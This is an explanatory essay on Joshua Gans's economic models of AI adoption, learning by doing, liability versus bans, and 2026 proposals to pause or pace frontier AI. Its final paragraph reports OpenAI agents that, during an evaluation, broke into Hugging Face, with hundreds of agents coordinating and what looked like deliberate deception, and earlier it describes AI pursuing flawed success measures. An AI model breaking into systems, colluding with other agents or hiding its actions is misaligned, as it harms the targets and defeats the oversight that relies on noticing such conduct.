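Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has argued that the only appropriate way to deal with AI's risks is to release products and learn from them. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that a little learning can lead to worse outcomes than none. In a process they call weak optimism, the developer becomes slightly more confident as long as no disaster happens, and continues even though a regulator with the same information would stop. If the technology is harmful, the developer can develop it a long way before finding out. They think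 this is most likely when harms are rare and extreme, like a pandemic or a financial crash, because there may be no smaller accidents to serve as a warning.

Altman's approach is more persuasive for harms that start small and grow with use. Fraud and misinformation may well be like this, and they are closer to the harms that Gans had in mind.

### More than one decision-maker

Gans also points out that his model has a single planner, whereas national governments make these decisions and can learn from each other, which weakens each government's reason to adopt early. Suppose two countries both put the probability of harm at 30%, can reverse adoption, and know that AI is either harmful in both or harmless in both. A country that adopts fully expects to gain 0.43. A country that waits while the other adopts gets the same information without adopting and expects to gain 0.63. If both wait, they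 learn nothing and gain nothing. Gans expects countries to produce too little of this kind of knowledge. The same problem would affect pilots, but less severely, because a country gives up much less by running one.

Besides firms and their incentives, Gans leaves out the possibility that AI will concentrate economic and political power. He doubts that governments would learn how to prevent this from closer study of the technology, in laboratories or in markets, and thinks prevention would probably require broader changes to institutions.

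Restricting access may even add to the problem, because it gives the developer and a few chosen users capabilities that others lack. In *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Platformer quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who observed that Mythos gave a private company powerful ways to attack almost every well-known software project.

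## What does the argument imply for regulation and for a pause?

Gans mostly prefers ways of regulating AI other than restricting access. A regulator can instead let adoption go ahead and step in when harm appears. Gans argues that harms found in real use are clearly real and so give regulators a strong reason to act. This kind of regulation need not slow adoption, but it works only if regulators can respond quickly and effectively. He proposes several policies to prepare them.

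### Preparing for harm

Although Gans doubts that laboratories can find many of AI's harms, he wants better tests, because testing could be the cheapest way to learn. He also recommends spending money in advance to reduce the damage d, and compares this spending to buying insurance. For example, governments could strengthen social security and education before AI replaces workers, and pay for cybersecurity and tools against misinformation.

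Gans's most unusual proposal is a library of historical records. He worries that somebody could one day use AI to forge documents and rewrite history. If a library registers authentic records on a blockchain now, with timestamps that nobody can alter, people will later have grounds to distrust any supposedly old document without such a timestamp. The library has to do this before the forgeries appear, so even a policy of dealing with harm afterwards requires some preparation.

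To make regulators faster, Gans turns to a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Governments would set goals, such as a low rate of fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators to meet them. Banks and social media platforms would have to hire one of these regulators. A bank's regulator might tell it which privacy techniques to use on customer data, or test techniques that the bank proposes. Gans likes the idea because the expertise would already exist when an unexpected harm appeared. He accepts that private regulators might end up serving the industry, which is a real danger if companies choose and pay their own.

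Finally, a regulator who discovers a harm can do little if there is no alternative to the harmful design. Gans wants public funding for AI designs that the market neglects, so that society has something to switch to. In effect, this would make adoption more reversible.

### Does mitigation reduce the need to learn?

Gans finds that mitigation and faster adoption are substitutes under learning by doing. When adoption is reversible, learning adds δµ(d − b) to the value of each unit of early adoption, so mitigation makes learning less valuable by reducing the damage d. For the planner at 30% in the earlier example, halving the damage from 4 to 2 cuts the value added by learning from 0.81 to 0.27.

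Gans concludes that mitigation would lower the rate of adoption, but this doesn't follow from his model. Mitigation reduces the planner's need to learn about the harm, but it also makes the first period safer, turning an expected loss of 0.2 into an expected gain of 0.4. The total return to early adoption therefore rises slightly, from 0.61 to 0.67, and the cutoff for full adoption rises from about 39% to 66%.

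The substitution matters more when mitigation takes time. Suppose better defences will be ready in the second period, whatever happens in the first, and will cut the damage from 4 to 1.5. At a 30% chance of harm, adopting fully at once is still worth 0.43 to the planner. Waiting for the defences is worth 0.9 × (1 − 0.3 × 1.5), or about 0.50, so the planner should wait even without learning anything in the meantime.

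Economic Policy's summary of Gans's view is that the case for a pause is a case for learning. An exception is that a pause can also give people time to build defences, but only if they can build them without first seeing the harm. That is more plausible for software security than for schools.

### Liability or restrictions?

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) compared liability for harm with bans and taxes. In the model, a technology has two competing designs, and scientists can improve each one in steps. The damage from a harmful design is greater than the benefit of one step but less than the benefit of two. Society can therefore respond to a harm either by switching designs or by improving the harmful design until its benefits outweigh the damage.

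Gans calls the second response doubling down. Suppose only one design has advanced, and it has turned out to be harmful. The planner should still assign most scientists to it if the other design is likely enough to be harmful too. The probability must be above 17% if the damage is 1.2 times the benefit of one step, and above 44% if it is 1.8 times. Supporting a variety of designs, as Gans had recommended earlier, is therefore not always the best use of scientists.

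Gans ranks four policies by expected welfare. A ban on research is the worst, because people keep using the harmful version and nobody can improve it. A ban on adoption stops the harmful use but leaves scientists no reason to improve the design. A tax equal to the damage does at least as well as a ban on adoption, since people can still adopt an improved version that is worth its cost. Liability for actual harm does at least as well as the tax, because developers and users must also consider harms that nobody has yet proved.

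The advantage of liability over the tax depends on the political assumption that regulators can tax only a design they know to be harmful. Gans makes this assumption because taxing on suspicion would be hard in practice. Under certain conditions, a tax on the expected harm of both designs would be ideal.

In the abstract of the July 2024 version, Gans wrote that ex post policies outperform ex ante restrictions in "most" scenarios. In the January 2025 revision, he changed this to "many" and made an upper limit on damage one of the main assumptions. Beyond that limit, he says, the case for bans is stronger. He also says that the precautionary motive may return if research can reveal harm. Gans published the final version in the Journal of Public Economics in 2025.

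We can conclude little about a pause from Gans's ranking. The bans in his comparison come after people have used a design and found it harmful. He calls them ex ante only because they come before the next round of research. The usual reasons for delay are also missing from his model, because adoption is fully reversible and the first round always has a positive expected value.

Liability has its own problems. A company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its means, and Gans accepts that it is fairly optimistic to assume liability would be imposed at all. Guerreiro and colleagues find that taxes on harm fail when developers and regulators disagree about the risks and regulators cannot observe what developers believe. Liability has a similar weakness, because a developer who wrongly thinks its system is safe expects to pay nothing.

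Liability, the policy Gans later favoured, can also slow innovation. In his first paper, he warned that the mere prospect of regulation could delay AI, and cited a finding by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability.

### What would a pause have to achieve?

The 2023 letter asked laboratories to pause training, not adoption, which partly weakens Gans's objection. People could have kept discovering GPT-4's harms by using it. But they would have learned little about any new harms from its successors, because nobody can study a system that hasn't been trained. The pause would have been most useful if the next models' harms resembled GPT-4's.

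The longer the period after a pause is relative to the pause itself, the fewer harms tests need to find for the pause to be worthwhile. In Gans's two-period model, an optimist who puts the probability of harm at 20% and cannot reverse adoption does better to wait if tests would find more than about 37% of real harms. If the second period instead counts ten times as much as the first, as when five years follow a six-month pause, finding one harm in thirty is enough.

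Waiting alone may not achieve even that. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, if a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate of 5% a year, so a six-month wait would reveal only about 2.5% of such harms. Researchers would have to use the pause for active testing.

A longer future also strengthens Gans's case when adoption is reversible and only use can reveal harm. The planner at 50%, who refused AI in the two-period example, should then adopt it fully, because accepting expected losses for a short period provides information that can be used over a much longer one. The length of a pause therefore doesn't determine whether it is wise. An optimist who can reverse adoption still shouldn't pause at all, unless the pause would also allow time to reduce the damage.

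### Amodei's proposals

The most prominent calls to slow AI in 2026 rely heavily on that last reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that companies should slow the improvement of AI so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed legislation to slow development, though he rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

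Under his plan, companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model, and government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test it. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees, and the government could block a model's training or release. Companies would also have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.

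Much of this is compatible with Gans's argument. Mandatory tests would raise λ, and licensed testers resemble Hadfield and Clark's private regulators. Evaluators inside a company can also watch how its staff use a model, which is a small form of learning by doing. The waiting period restricts only one use of a new model, so the public could adopt the model in the meantime and discover other harms.

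The wait does block learning about what happens when a new model immediately helps to build the next. Amodei fears that this process could accelerate out of control, in which case nobody could rely on reversing it. That harm falls under Gans's irreversible case, where his argument for learning through full use doesn't apply.

In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain a year or two. The 60-to-90-day wait would gain less, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. His median estimate is that the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and full automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

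Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the postponement helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Lifland estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If he is right, almost all the benefit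 comes from the work staff did during that time.

Some critics want much more. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls for a complete stop. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, and wants to pause AI research while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China. A pause for diplomacy could be worthwhile even if nobody learned anything about AI's harms. These critics also worry about existential risk, which Gans leaves out of his model.

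Amodei is less confident in liability than Gans is. He calls for regulation in addition to existing liability, "not either alone", in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He would also hold companies responsible only when they fail to take reasonable care, whereas companies in Gans's model pay whenever their technology causes harm. Under Amodei's rule, a careful company has no financial reason to worry about harms that reasonable care would not prevent.

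### Gans and Acemoglu in 2026

Gans has been more cautious in public than his model's case for full adoption might suggest. In his June 2024 essay, he wrote that a pause "may indeed be advisable", as long as the fears behind it rest on more than speculation. But he preferred small experiments and reforms to institutions and infrastructure that would make adoption easier to reverse. He gave social media as a warning, because many people now worry about its effect on children's mental health, but the platforms are so widespread that regulators have no simple remedy.

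Two years later, in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Gans built a model in which delaying release can be the best policy. A bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. Early access to an AI model gives the bank time to make repairs, and liability determines how much effort it puts into them.

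Full liability is not always best. An attacker who expects rapid repairs will hurry, and the extra spending on defence can then cost more than the harm it prevents. Depending on the value of wider access, the best policy may be immediate release, staged access or withholding the model. The delay here is for repairing known security weaknesses, not for finding out whether AI is harmful.

Gans still objects to broad restrictions. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) collects questions about AI that Acemoglu posted on Twitter in October 2026, along with Gans's replies. Acemoglu suspects that AI companies are building "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. On this view, AI systems learn to pursue measures of success that cannot fully capture what people want, and they malfunction more as people demand more of them. Gans describes Acemoglu's solution as confining AI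 to safe domains and treating it more like a pathogen than an everyday tool.

Gans replied that such restrictions would block experimentation and leave what remained to a few people. If governments and companies had taken this approach from the start, he argued, most people would never have used AI. He admitted to some bias, since the restrictions would probably rule out the AI start-up All Day TA. He would rather manage the risks after they appear, and is optimistic because societies have learned to live with people, who also have distortions.

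Gans's position is closer than it sounds to the proposal to confine AI to safe domains. In his model, such confinement amounts to partial adoption, which is optimal even for some optimists when adoption is irreversible, provided that the limits are temporary. His best reply is that people may learn little about risky uses from safe ones, and that regulators cannot tell the two apart until people have tried both.

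Acemoglu's side has a good answer to the comparison with people. Societies control people largely after the fact, through courts and reputations, but this depends on noticing what they have done. The OpenAI agents that caused harm during an evaluation in 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang noted that hundreds of agents had worked together over an extended period, and the political scientist Rob Reich was most worried by what looked like deliberate deception. Gans's case for learning by doing assumes that wide use reveals harm, which is less likely if AI systems can hide what they do.
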